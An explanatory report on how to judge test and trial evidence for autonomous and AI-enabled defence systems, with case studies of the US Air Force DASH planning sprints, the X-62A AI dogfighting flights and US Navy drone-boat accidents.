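# Assurance evidence for autonomous and AI-enabled systems in defence and civil use

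## What counts as assurance evidence

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. It matters for machines that act without a person directing each move, such as driverless cars, uncrewed boats and pilotless aircraft, and for software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to help people plan. Before such a system enters service, someone has to judge whether it is safe and effective enough, based on evidence such as trials, simulation runs, failure statistics, records of earlier service and checks on individual components. The central problem of the field is how far evidence from a test applies in actual use.

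Assurance evidence can concern how a team built the system or how the finished product performs. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), counts sound engineering processes, and proof that the team followed them, as evidence about how the system was built. Evidence about the product comes from tests and service records. It can be of high quality but covers only what people had the time and means to try. Dstl also wants teams to look for evidence against the system by trying hard to make it misbehave, and says a team that finds nothing wrong has probably not looked hard enough. The amount of evidence should grow with the risk and with exposure to it, so a handful of vehicles on a short task need less than an airliner type that flies for years. Dstl says it is still an open question how much evidence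 is enough.

### Autonomous systems and AI-enabled systems

An autonomous system chooses its own actions within a task, without a person directing each one. An AI-enabled system has at least one function that depends on AI, whether or not the system is autonomous. A tool that ranks possible plans for a headquarters staff is AI-enabled but not autonomous, because the staff decide and act. A boat that steers around traffic using rules written by programmers is autonomous, but whether it is also AI-enabled depends on the definition of AI used.

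The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task and AI as a means of doing it. It counts complex hand-written rules as AI and allows for autonomous systems that use no machine learning. Dstl instead includes AI in its definition of autonomy, so by that definition every autonomous system contains some AI.

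For evidence, it is more useful to distinguish learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, from those that follow hand-written rules. In DoD's example of a driverless ground vehicle, a vision component may have learned from data while the route planner follows rules, and a third component combines their outputs to control braking and steering. Testers can examine each component alone, but they then have to test the assembled vehicle because some interactions appear only there.

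### Safety and performance

Safety concerns harm, while performance concerns how well the system does its job. A patrol boat that never leaves the quay won't collide with anything, but it won't patrol either. A boat that stays a mile away from every ship may be very safe but useless for inspecting a suspicious one. Doing nothing can also be unsafe. Dstl points out that a stationary car is fine in a parking space but dangerous in the middle lane of a motorway.

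Singapore's navy operates uncrewed patrol boats, and their commander told the armed forces' magazine, Pioneer, that they were "robustly tested to make sure they are safe and effective" (*Navy’s unmanned vessels patrolling S’pore waters*). Safety and effectiveness are separate claims, and a result that supports one may not support the other. DoD (2024), in its manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, also distinguishes them. The manual directs testers to determine effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, for weapons, lethality. It lists system safety separately, as a matter that informs effectiveness and suitability.

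### Claim, evidence and argument

Take an invented patrol boat, somewhat like Singapore's, that must avoid other vessels.

- The claim: on patrol in a busy strait, with nobody aboard, the boat keeps clear of other vessels.
- The evidence: in 50 daylight encounters that a test team staged in sheltered water, each with one other vessel, the boat never came closer than 200 metres.
- The argument: the boat on patrol will carry the same sensors and software, the staged encounters resemble those in the strait, and a boat that keeps 200 metres away in the tests has enough margin to stay clear at sea.

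The test result describes 50 afternoons of work in sheltered water. It is evidence about the strait only with an argument that connects the two, and any part of that argument could be false.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links evidence to a claim about a system. Engineers often set it out as a diagram. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is safety. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe what happens when the claim, the evidence or the argument is missing. Confidence in a claim has no basis if there is no evidence for it. Testing without a claim is unfocused, and may fill the required forms without informing anyone's judgement. They worry most about having a claim and evidence with no sound argument linking them, because this looks like assurance.

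Public accounts of the Singapore boats contain a good deal of evidence. According to Naval News' *Meet Singapore’s New Maritime Security Unmanned Surface Vessels*, engineers from two defence agencies analysed traffic patterns in the Singapore Strait to design the collision-avoidance algorithm. They then tested it in simulation for more than nine months before installing it and going to sea with a safety crew aboard. The trade outlet NextGen Defense reports over a thousand hours of testing before the patrols. Assurance also needs an argument for what those hours show, which depends on the traffic the boats met, the software they were running, and whether the crew ever had to take over.

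### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

Testing produces data on a system under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then weighs the evaluation together with operational need, cost and schedule, and decides whether to put the system into service. Richard and colleagues call this decision the determination to field. For the invented boat, the instruments log a closest approach of 200 metres, an evaluator compares that with a required minimum of 150 metres, and someone senior decides whether the boat sails.

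Usage of "test" and "evaluation" varies a little. Dstl uses "test" only for a pass-or-fail check of a single function and "evaluation" for an overall judgement that combines many tests with experimental use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, a 2026 update of its plan to reform military testing, describes the two together as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence to understand systems, improve them, and assure that they are safe and fit for purpose.

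The decision to field a system is separate from the evidence for it. An authority may field a system on thin evidence because the need is urgent, or reject a well-tested one because it costs too much. A navy's decision to put a boat on patrol therefore shows that somebody accepted the evidence but does not add to it, although records of what the boat then does on patrol may. US rules for autonomous weapons make this separation formal. According to DoD's guidebook, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before fielding.

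Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against its users' needs. If the specification requires a boat to stay at least 150 metres from other vessels, a test run in which it stays 200 metres away verifies it on that point. The boat could still fail validation if 150 metres is the wrong distance for a strait full of tankers.

Developmental testing happens during design, to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. Operational testing assesses whether the system does its job with typical users in realistic conditions. For cybersecurity tests, DoD (2023) says an operationally representative environment may include operators and maintainers, support documentation, threats, and other systems that exchange information with the one under test. Programmes traditionally ran developmental and operational testing as separate stages in sequence,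 but US policy now favours letting them overlap.

All of this assumes an operating domain, meaning the stated conditions of place, weather, speed, traffic and threat in which the system has to work. (Texts on road vehicles call this the "operational design domain".) Dstl gives the example of a vehicle built for American interstates, which should not be expected to do well on British country roads. The domain for the Singapore boats is a strait with over 1,000 ships a day (Koh, 2021) and constantly changing winds and currents (MINDEF, *Fact Sheet*). The domain should also cover unwelcome inputs, such as pictures from a faulty camera or signals that an attacker has altered. Richard and colleagues observe that road conditions are fairly easy to state in advance, but that this is harder for a military setting with an active opponent.

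### Why checking against a specification is not enough

For a conventional product, the argument from evidence to claim rests mostly on the specification. Engineers start with what the system should do and break that into increasingly precise requirements until a tester can check each one. If the system meets every requirement and the breakdown was sound, there is good reason to expect the whole to work. Two things weaken this argument for autonomous systems.

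A neural network learns from data, so nobody writes down the rule by which it decides that a patch of pixels is a fishing boat. The training images express the requirement instead, but only partially, as Dstl says. A tester therefore can't trace a requirement such as "detect small craft at 500 metres" to specific lines of code. If the detector fails a test, the developers may not know what to change. They may also lack a simple statement of the correct output for each input, which they would need to run large numbers of tests automatically.

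The other is the environment, and it causes trouble even for a boat that runs entirely on hand-written rules. DoD's guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects while it picks up a tool. "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool". A list of objects to avoid leaves out whatever its writers did not think of, which at sea might be a kayak, a drifting net or a half-sunk container. If the engineers strike the requirement as untestable, the designer no longer knows what to build.

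Ships are covered by the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. But according to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), the duties these rules create in traffic that mixes crewed and autonomous ships remain ambiguous and depend on context, and checking that an algorithm applies the rules reliably is still a major safety problem.

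Richard and colleagues argue that established test methods require testers to be able to divide or bound the possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole. Testers don't need a complete list of situations, and have never had one. A tester might treat all slow crossings from the right as one class, try a few of them, and concentrate on the edges of the class, where faults tend to occur. The paper is about AI agents in military headquarters, for which this condition is much harder to meet than for a boat. A learned detector still makes it somewhat harder to meet for a boat, because small changes to an input, invisible to a person, can produce a wrong output. Two pictures that a tester would put in the same class may therefore produce different outputs.

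Engineers can still specify part of the system's behaviour. Dstl recommends concentrating on the requirements that affect safe operation, and values behaviours that engineers can phrase as "always" or "never". For example, a tester can check "Never turn across the bow of a ship within 300 metres" without knowing everything in the strait.

### Four matches between test and service

Because a complete specification is out of reach, assurance depends more on how closely the test resembles the service that follows. Richard and colleagues point out that testers collect their evidence from a particular test article, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points and with particular measures. This evidence supports a claim about the system in service only to the extent that the test article and conditions match those in service, the sampled points are representative and the measures are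 relevant to operation.

The system in service has to be the same one that was tested, and small differences count. Developers often train an algorithm on large computers and then run it on smaller hardware that stores numbers less precisely. Dstl advises testing again after any change to data, algorithm or hardware. People aboard are part of the system too. *Singapore begins uncrewed deployments of MARSEC USV* (Rahmat, 2025) reports that operations began in 2023 with two people on each boat, and that uncrewed deployments started only in January 2025. To use a clean record from the crewed period as evidence for the uncrewed boat, one would need to know how often the crew stepped in and what would have happened if they had not.

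Test conditions should match conditions of use. The invented boat met one vessel at a time, but in a busy strait it could meet several at once. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a simulated stress test of a deliberately simplified collision-avoidance system. When several ships threaten at once, the system cannot take all of them into account and picks its actions by ranking the threats in sequence. The test method searches for routes of the other ships that end in a collision. A boat with that limitation could pass all 50 single-vessel encounters and still hit something when two ships converge on it. For learned components, a difference between the data in use and the data in training or testing is usually called distribution shift.

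*Representative samples.* Even when a boat is tested in the right strait, testers must choose which encounters to try. Recorded traffic represents ordinary days fairly but probably contains few near-collisions, so a boat can do well on it without facing a hard case. A search for collisions over-represents hard cases. It is good at exposing faults, but the share of its runs that end badly does not estimate how often the boat will fail on patrol. Learned components add the risk that the test reuses material from training. DoD's manual therefore calls for an independent test set that shares no item with the training data, that the developers never see, and that includes some examples unlike anything in training.

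*Relevant measures.* The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. Suppose the boat's detector correctly identifies 99 per cent of the vessels in a set of photographs. In that figure, a missed yacht on the horizon counts the same as a missed ferry dead ahead, and whether the boat turned in time is not measured. Closest approach is a better measure for the claim that the boat keeps clear of other vessels, but it is still a poor measure for the claim that the boat can patrol.

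A test result can still be useful when the system or conditions tested differ from those in service. Sometimes engineers can argue that the difference is harmless, as with a new coat of paint, and sometimes testers can run the missing cases. Otherwise, the claim has to be narrowed to what the tests covered. The 50 encounters might support the claim that the boat keeps clear of a single vessel in daylight and sheltered water, and a navy could field the boat for those conditions if it had some way of keeping the boat within them.

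## Concept-development experiments

A concept-development experiment tests whether a proposed capability improves results by varying it, usually before a product exists. An acceptance test checks a finished product against requirements set beforehand. Both can involve the same soldiers, screens and timed tasks, but a good result in an experiment is evidence that the capability helps, not that a product meets its requirements.

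*A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008), which Kass wrote after 25 years of designing and analysing field tests and experiments for the US military, counts an experiment as a failure when it leaves people unable to decide whether a change had an effect. An experiment that shows convincingly that a device makes no difference therefore succeeds. Acceptance tests apply a different standard. If new sensors raise the share of targets a unit detects from 30 to 45 per cent, an experimenter would count this as a clear success because the sensors made a difference, but they would fail an acceptance test if the contract required 80 per cent.

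*Code of Best Practice Experimentation* (2002), a handbook from the Pentagon's Command and Control Research Program, names three uses of experiments, which are roughly to try something and see what happens (discovery), to check a stated prediction (hypothesis testing), and to show an audience something the organisers already believe works (demonstration). The handbook also raises the concern that many events labelled experiments taught the Department of Defense less than they could have.

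### What a valid experiment needs

Kass treats every experiment as a question about whether A causes B, and divides it into five elements. The treatment is the possible cause, such as a new sensor. The experimental unit is whoever uses it. The effect is the result the experimenters expect to change. A trial is one observation of the unit with or without the new capability, including all the surrounding conditions. The analysis compares one trial with another.

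In his example of a two-day exercise, a unit searches for targets with its current sensors on the first day and with new ones on the second, and the experimenters compare the percentages of targets detected. They can conclude that the new sensors help only if four requirements hold.

The unit must be able to use the new capability. Kass calls it almost a truism that most experiments mainly show that the capability wasn't ready. The software crashes, the operators have had too little training, or nobody has yet worked out good tactics for the capability.

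The experimenters must also be able to detect a change. If targets, visibility and record-keeping vary a lot from trial to trial, that variation can hide a real improvement. Running more trials and holding conditions steady both help.

If detections rise, the experimenters have to isolate the cause. In the two-day exercise, the operators may have performed better on the second day because they had practised on the first. A control group would reveal a practice effect, as would having half the operators start with the new sensors.

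Finally, the result must carry over to operations. That depends on having ordinary units as participants, a realistic scenario, and an opponent who reacts.

Kass argues that no single experiment can fully meet all four requirements. Steady conditions and repeated trials make a change easier to detect and explain, but real operations are neither steady nor repeatable. Letting the opponent improvise makes the experiment more realistic but its results harder to interpret. Kass would put control first when the expected effect is small and its exact size matters, and realism first when the expected effect is large but may not appear at all with typical units.

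### Four methods, and why experimenters combine them

Kass sorts military experiments into four methods, each with its own weak spot.

| Method | How it runs | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic war game | Staff officers plan moves for two sides and a neutral cell decides the outcomes, often for the same campaign played twice | Shows large differences in outcome between strategies | Two playings differ in so many ways that the cause stays unclear |
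| Constructive simulation | A computer fights the whole battle, with no human input after the start | Identical battles, repeated with one thing changed, reveal both the change and its cause | Rests on many assumptions that critics can dispute |
| Human-in-the-loop experiment | Real staff make decisions in real time about a simulated battle | Captures human decision-making | People vary, and they often play differently against a computer |
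| Field experiment | Real units use working prototypes in a real environment | Closest to operations | Few repeat trials, and the prototype has to work |

In a campaign of experiments, each event compensates for weaknesses in others. One common pattern, which Kass calls model-exercise-model, begins with simulation runs of many force configurations. The organisers test the most promising configuration in a large exercise with live opponents. They then adjust the simulation to match what happened and use it to explore what they had no time to try in the exercise.

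Kass recommends using the scenario that gives the new capability its best chance for the exercise. If the capability can't succeed there, it probably won't succeed elsewhere. This is a sensible way to discard bad ideas, but it means that any success was achieved under deliberately favourable conditions.

Experimenters accept false positives for a similar reason. Kass thinks that early in a campaign, keeping good ideas matters more than weeding out every bad one, because later, more realistic experiments will catch the mistakes. Passing an early experiment justifies testing the idea in a harder one. Using the early result as evidence for fielding skips the later experiments that made the leniency reasonable.

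### The DASH sprints

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each sprint, software companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In Kass's terms, the software is the treatment and a crew of battle managers is the experimental unit. The crews work on simulated battles, so these are human-in-the-loop experiments.

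In the DASH-1 sprint in April 2025, software tools worked out which actions towards a given object, from attack to rescue, were possible, permissible and desirable. According to an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), battle managers first worked through a scenario without the tools, then through similar but not identical scenarios with them. Average decision time fell sevenfold, according to the colonel who led the sprint, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. The software made errors about as often as people did.

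The tools needed little training, so DASH-1 seems to have met the requirement that Kass expects most experiments to fail. However, as in his two-day sensor exercise, the old method came first. Crews worked without the tools and then with them, and Henley mentions no crew that did the reverse. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole sevenfold drop, but it may explain part of it, and the comparison can't separate the effect of practice from that of the tools.

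DASH-2 followed in July 2025, and its task was matching weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the series, gave reporters the best-known figures: the software took about eight seconds to produce 10 courses of action (outline plans), while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates this as a 400-fold difference in rate. The official account, U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, instead reports 30 times more options than human-only teams, and adds that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The ratios clearly rest on different ways of counting, but on any of them the gain in speed is far too large to be noise.

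Officials disagreed more about quality. The U.S. Department of War said the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", while Claude said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon against a target under cloud. He said the errors were subtle, which makes them harder for a person to catch, and attributed them partly to the two-week schedule.

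Both accounts could be true, because software could be "on par" with the human crews and still make many errors. Neither account gives the crews' success rate in DASH-2. If they got 70 per cent right, for example, software on par with them was wrong three times in ten. According to the official account, a single change to an algorithm would in one case have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. That estimate is for problems whose answers the developers had already seen, so only a test on new problems could show whether the change works more widely.

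### Twenty problems and six thousand answers

Even if every answer is scored without error, a test of 20 problems gives only a rough estimate of a tool's quality. If a tool gives one answer to each problem and the judges accept 19, it scores 95 per cent, but its true success rate over all problems of that kind could be quite different.

The usual exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the range of true rates that fit the result. At the low end is the rate p at which a tool would get 19 or more right only 2.5 per cent of the time:

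20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.751

At the high end is the rate at which it would get 19 or fewer right only 2.5 per cent of the time:

1 − p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.999

The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about 75 to 99.9 per cent. The result is consistent with a tool that is wrong anywhere from one time in four to about one time in 800.

The 6,000 answers are not independent, because they cover only 20 problems and the 300 or so answers to each problem share the same targets, weapons and weather. If the software ignores cloud, it may repeat the error in most of its answers to a cloudy problem. An interval of about 94.4 to 95.5 per cent, which assumes 6,000 independent answers of which 95 per cent were valid, would therefore be too narrow.

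Statisticians handle such clusters by calculating an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of answers, m is the number per problem, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same problem. With 6,000 answers and 300 per problem, the effective sample size is about 190 if the correlation is 0.1, about 40 if it is 0.5, and 20 if answers to the same problem always succeed or fail together. The Air Force gave no figure for estimating the correlation, but nothing about the task suggests that it was close to zero.

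### The best of seven tools

DASH-3, held in September 2025, required fuller plans. A plan for a bomber strike, for example, might have to include the route, refuelling, jamming and the suppression of air defences. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best machine's plans were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent for people's plans. People took around 19 minutes, and the software took less than a minute. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output from an AI model).

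Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, added several qualifications in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers put participants under heavy time pressure and chose problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the 97 per cent tool had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use.

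The gap between 97 and 48 per cent may therefore be due partly to the algorithm, partly to the company's preparation and partly to the strain on the people. It might be fair to count the preparation as part of the product if a company could repeat it quickly in a war. Tired people also face unfamiliar problems in real operations. But the experiment can't show how large the gap would be for experienced planners doing familiar work. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes Ohlund as saying that the organisers rotated operators of mixed experience through the event, which should at least have reduced the effect of any one person's skill.

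Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense states how many problems or plans the judges scored, what the criteria for validity were, how the other tools scored, or whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Breaking Defense identifies the judges only by reporting that "the Air Force evaluated" the plans. If 97 per cent is a rounded share of scored plans, there were at least 29 of them, since 28 out of 29 is the smallest sample that gives that figure. The percentage does not show how many separate problems they covered.

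The comparison is also uneven because 97 per cent is the best tool's score, while 48 per cent seems to describe the human plans as a whole. The winner's score in a contest tends to exaggerate how good it is, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 85 per cent and attempted 20 problems, with independent results, the best score would average about 95 per cent.

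- The chance that a given tool gets at least 19 right is 20 × 0.85¹⁹ × 0.15 + 0.85²⁰, or about 0.176.
- The chance that none of the seven does so is (1 − 0.176)⁷, or about 0.26.
- The chance that the best of them scores 95 per cent or more is therefore about 74 per cent.

On average, the winner would score just under 95 per cent, ten points above its true rate, and should fall back to about 85 per cent in a rerun on fresh problems. The calculation uses Henley's count of seven teams in DASH-3. Using Breaking Defense's count of six tools lowers the 74 per cent to 69. The calculation also assumes that the tools' successes are independent. If the tools all tend to fail on the same hard problems, the effect is smaller.

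The DASH-3 tools probably did differ in quality, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the winner's result, and even 85 per cent would be far above 48. But the calculation is a reason not to use 97 per cent as an estimate of how often the tool will be right. Publishing all seven scores would help, and so would a rerun.

### From the laboratory to operations

Weather shows how hard it is to apply these results to operations. The DASH-2 error that Claude described was due to weather. In DASH-3, the simulation could not fully include weather data in the battle, so people announced its effects by hand, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the later software would choose the right sensor under cloud. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was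 one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The next event, which the Air Force called MASH, joined some of the steps in May 2026 by linking tools from different companies. One tool identified possible actions, another matched weapons to them, and a third built the plan. When tools are linked this way, an error in one can carry through to the plan. If each tool is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and the plan needs all three to be right, it will be right about 73 per cent of the time.

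In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes the operators at MASH as "expert evaluators" who gave feedback to developers sitting behind them. The developers changed the software as they went, and the organisers saw more and better plans in the second week. This is a good way to improve a tool but a weak way to measure it, because the software and the operators' skill were changing at the same time and the evaluators were helping to build what they evaluated. One captain estimated that his team could do five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis of the data was continuing, and gave no figures for validity.

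Another two-week sprint took place in July 2026, according to a caption in Henley's U.S. Air Force article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. This time, government software compared runs with and without the companies' tools and showed everyone the results as they came in. Henley calls these results "process execution metrics" and reports no numbers for speed or validity. Such metrics could show that a crew finished sooner, but someone would have to judge separately whether its plan would have worked.

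In April 2026, an Army brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI tools in a large exercise in Louisiana against a live opposing force. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told Breaking Defense that the tools helped the brigade send a first warning order to its battalions in under half an hour (*Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). The battalions had their defences ready 72 hours early. But the brigade chose not to use AI to develop courses of action, which was the task in DASH-3, because in Bell's view large language models don't understand three-dimensional space. This is one commander's judgement about one kind of software, with no scores to support it, and some DASH tools may work quite differently. It does show that staff who are free to choose may use AI for tasks other than the one an experiment sets.

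Experiments may be the only evidence available for some systems. Miller (2025), in *Then What?*, notes that certain fast-track US programmes have no formal developmental or operational testing and rely on experimentation events. He wants those events to examine early whether people could use the technology in operations. His example is an experimental rifle scope that solved a real tactical problem but needed batteries, and the burden of carrying spares ruled it out for individual riflemen.

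For an authority in that position, DASH shows a speed gain large enough to justify more work. The tools are also usable, and operators liked them. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, says in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that some operators would have taken them "tomorrow". Later testers can use the errors to decide where to look, starting with sensors and weather.

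Estimating a failure rate in service would require a different event, with frozen software and new problems from real operations, including their weather and classified data. Judges would score the plans without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have to score both the software's proposed plans and those the crew finally approved, since a crew may catch a bad plan or make a good one worse.

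## Field trials and evaluation campaigns

A field trial runs a working system in a real physical environment, under conditions the organisers choose or limit. The Air Force's planning tools only had to handle a simulated battle, while a boat on trial also has to handle waves, weak radio links, stalled engines and human error. The value of a trial's result as evidence depends heavily on how the organisers ran it.

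### How a field trial runs

Trial organisers first need a place where a failure is unlikely to hurt anyone. Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, in *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, a 2019 paper from the British test-range operator QinetiQ, describe closed ranges at Aberporth in Wales and in the Hebrides. They think Aberporth, though smaller, is likely to suit early trials of autonomous systems better, partly because optical instruments can more easily cover short-range activity and record behaviour independently. Independent records matter because a boat's own log of its closest approach to another vessel comes from the same sensors that may have missed that vessel.

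A closed range also lacks many of the difficulties of real operations. The QinetiQ paper recommends scenarios that include extreme weather and the threat of collision. It proposes starting with simulation, then flying the autonomous aircraft in segregated airspace, and reducing its separation from crewed aircraft only as confidence grows.

Someone must be able to stop the system at any point in a trial. A safety pilot can do this on an aircraft, while an uncrewed boat may have a remote stop command or a lock that keeps the autonomy software switched off. The stop has to work independently of the software on trial, or one fault could send the boat off course and disable the stop as well. The crew also need to agree beforehand on a rule for when to step in, because stepping in early will interrupt many runs that would have ended well, but waiting risks an accident.

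The team then records the software version and freezes it for all the runs it wants to count together. If developers fix a problem during the trial, the count starts again unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the earlier results. Figueiredo and colleagues warn that a project in continual development may offer testers "no stable baseline", and that a system that learns during the trial may give a different result each time.

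Runs that end early make scoring harder. The hypothetical patrol boat from the start of this report completed 50 encounters without coming within 200 metres of another vessel. Suppose the team had planned 60, but high winds cancelled four before they began, and the safety crew took over in another six because they thought the boat was getting too close.

- Counting only completed runs, the boat succeeded in 50 out of 50.
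- Counting each takeover as a failure, it succeeded in 50 out of 56, or 89 per cent.

The boat's own success rate in those 56 runs lies somewhere between the two, because it might have turned in time in some of the six. The team can replay those six in simulation to find out, but the reliability of the result will depend on the simulator's accuracy. The four cancelled runs aren't failures, but without them the trial provides little evidence about how the boat performs in high winds.

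A reader who wasn't there can use a trial result as evidence only if the report states:

- the site, weather and traffic, and what the organisers kept out
- the hardware and software version in each run, with every change between runs
- how many runs the team planned, started, aborted and completed, and why each aborted run ended
- every intervention by a safety crew, remote operator or automatic stop, and the rule for stepping in
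- what people did as a matter of routine, such as steering out of harbour or restarting the software
- the measure and the pass mark, when the team fixed them, and who did the scoring
- faults and accidents outside the scored runs, including those during set-up and towing.

### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

In August 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest in which AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning agent, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. These were gun fights, and the simulator gave the agent exact data on its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would have to get from its sensors. The score is good evidence of manoeuvring skill in that simulator.

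DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then moved such agents from simulation into the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the move took less than three years. Developers uploaded their software in early December 2022 and made several flights over a few days at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 test flights between then and September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a live opponent.

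Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, also reports 21 flights and adds that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across them. That averages about 5,000 lines between consecutive flights. Line counts are a crude measure, since a thousand changed lines may leave behaviour as it was, while retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour without changing the code, but the 21 flights should still not be treated as 21 trials of one system.

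The changes were part of the method. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says that agents trained in simulation have to fly so that engineers can check how the simulator differs from live flight. The X-62A's "safety trip system", the official adds, lets a team update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. The argument that the flights were safe seems to have rested more on this system and on the safety pilots aboard, who could disengage the AI, than on any proof about the agent itself.

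The team built up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Kohler reports that the safety pilots did not have to use the switch "at any point during the dogfights". He doesn't say how many dogfights there were, or whether the pilots or the trip system intervened during other parts of the 21 flights.

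AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that the Air Force did not disclose who won. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that a well-protected team can test learned agents close to a crewed aircraft, but it does not establish how well the agents fight or how safe they would be without a pilot aboard. The test school's chief pilot, Bill Gray, told Kohler that dogfighting was only "the problem to solve" so that testing of AI in the air could begin, and by that standard the flights succeeded.

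The flights continued after the first 21. In April 2024 the Air Force announced that its Secretary, Frank Kendall, would soon ride in the X-62A to watch the AI in simulated combat. DARPA's *ACE* page confirms that demonstrations of combat manoeuvres continued that year.

### The US Navy's drone boats

In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy tests off California. They involved small uncrewed boats that the Pentagon was rushing to buy under Replicator, its programme to field thousands of drones. One of the boats was the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat made by BlackSea.

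The first accident happened on 23 June, before the planned test had properly begun. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives the fullest account. Support boats were towing several GARCs out of harbour with their engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. The autonomy mode came on in one GARC, which was running L3Harris software. In that mode the boat had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, a reasonable rule for open water that it could not follow under tow. It sped off and swerved until it capsized the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control of the GARC. Another crew pulled him from the water, and he was not seriously hurt.

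In July, one boat stalled during a test designed to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the sea. Reuters identified the makers of the two boats as Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a video of a black boat approaching a drifting grey one at high speed.

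Accounts of the causes differ. The Navy told DefenseScoop that the towed boat had received an "inadvertent command", but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had disabled the safety lock by mistake. Reuters' unnamed source blames both accidents on a mix of human error and software failure, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. These explanations are compatible for the June accident, in which a person sent the wrong message and the design allowed that one message to remove the lock.

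Manson reports that engineers responded by adding a physical button to block accidental commands and making the boats display their mode prominently, and that rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon had paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

Communications also failed, according to internal Navy documents obtained by Reuters and reported in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). During tests in April 2025, the satellite network Starlink struggled to carry enough data to control several boats and aircraft at once. In August, a global Starlink outage left two dozen boats adrift for almost an hour. A trial of one boat would probably have missed the first problem, because it appears only when many vehicles share a link.

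These reports show that certain failures can happen, but they give no failure rate because they omit how many runs the boats made. A large number of tests is not enough on its own either. When Reuters reported failures of drones made by another company, Anduril, a spokesperson called them "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said the company was constantly trying out new capabilities. If those tests were first attempts at different capabilities, they would not give a failure rate for a finished product.

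The Navy has since reorganised how it buys these systems twice. In late 2025 it put about 200 projects from 25 offices under one executive, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO* report. In August 2026 it removed her and changed the structure again, as Military Times' *Navy removes the head of its drone program* (2026) describes. The accidents do not fully explain these changes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had finished a classified report criticising the old structure in March 2025, before either accident.

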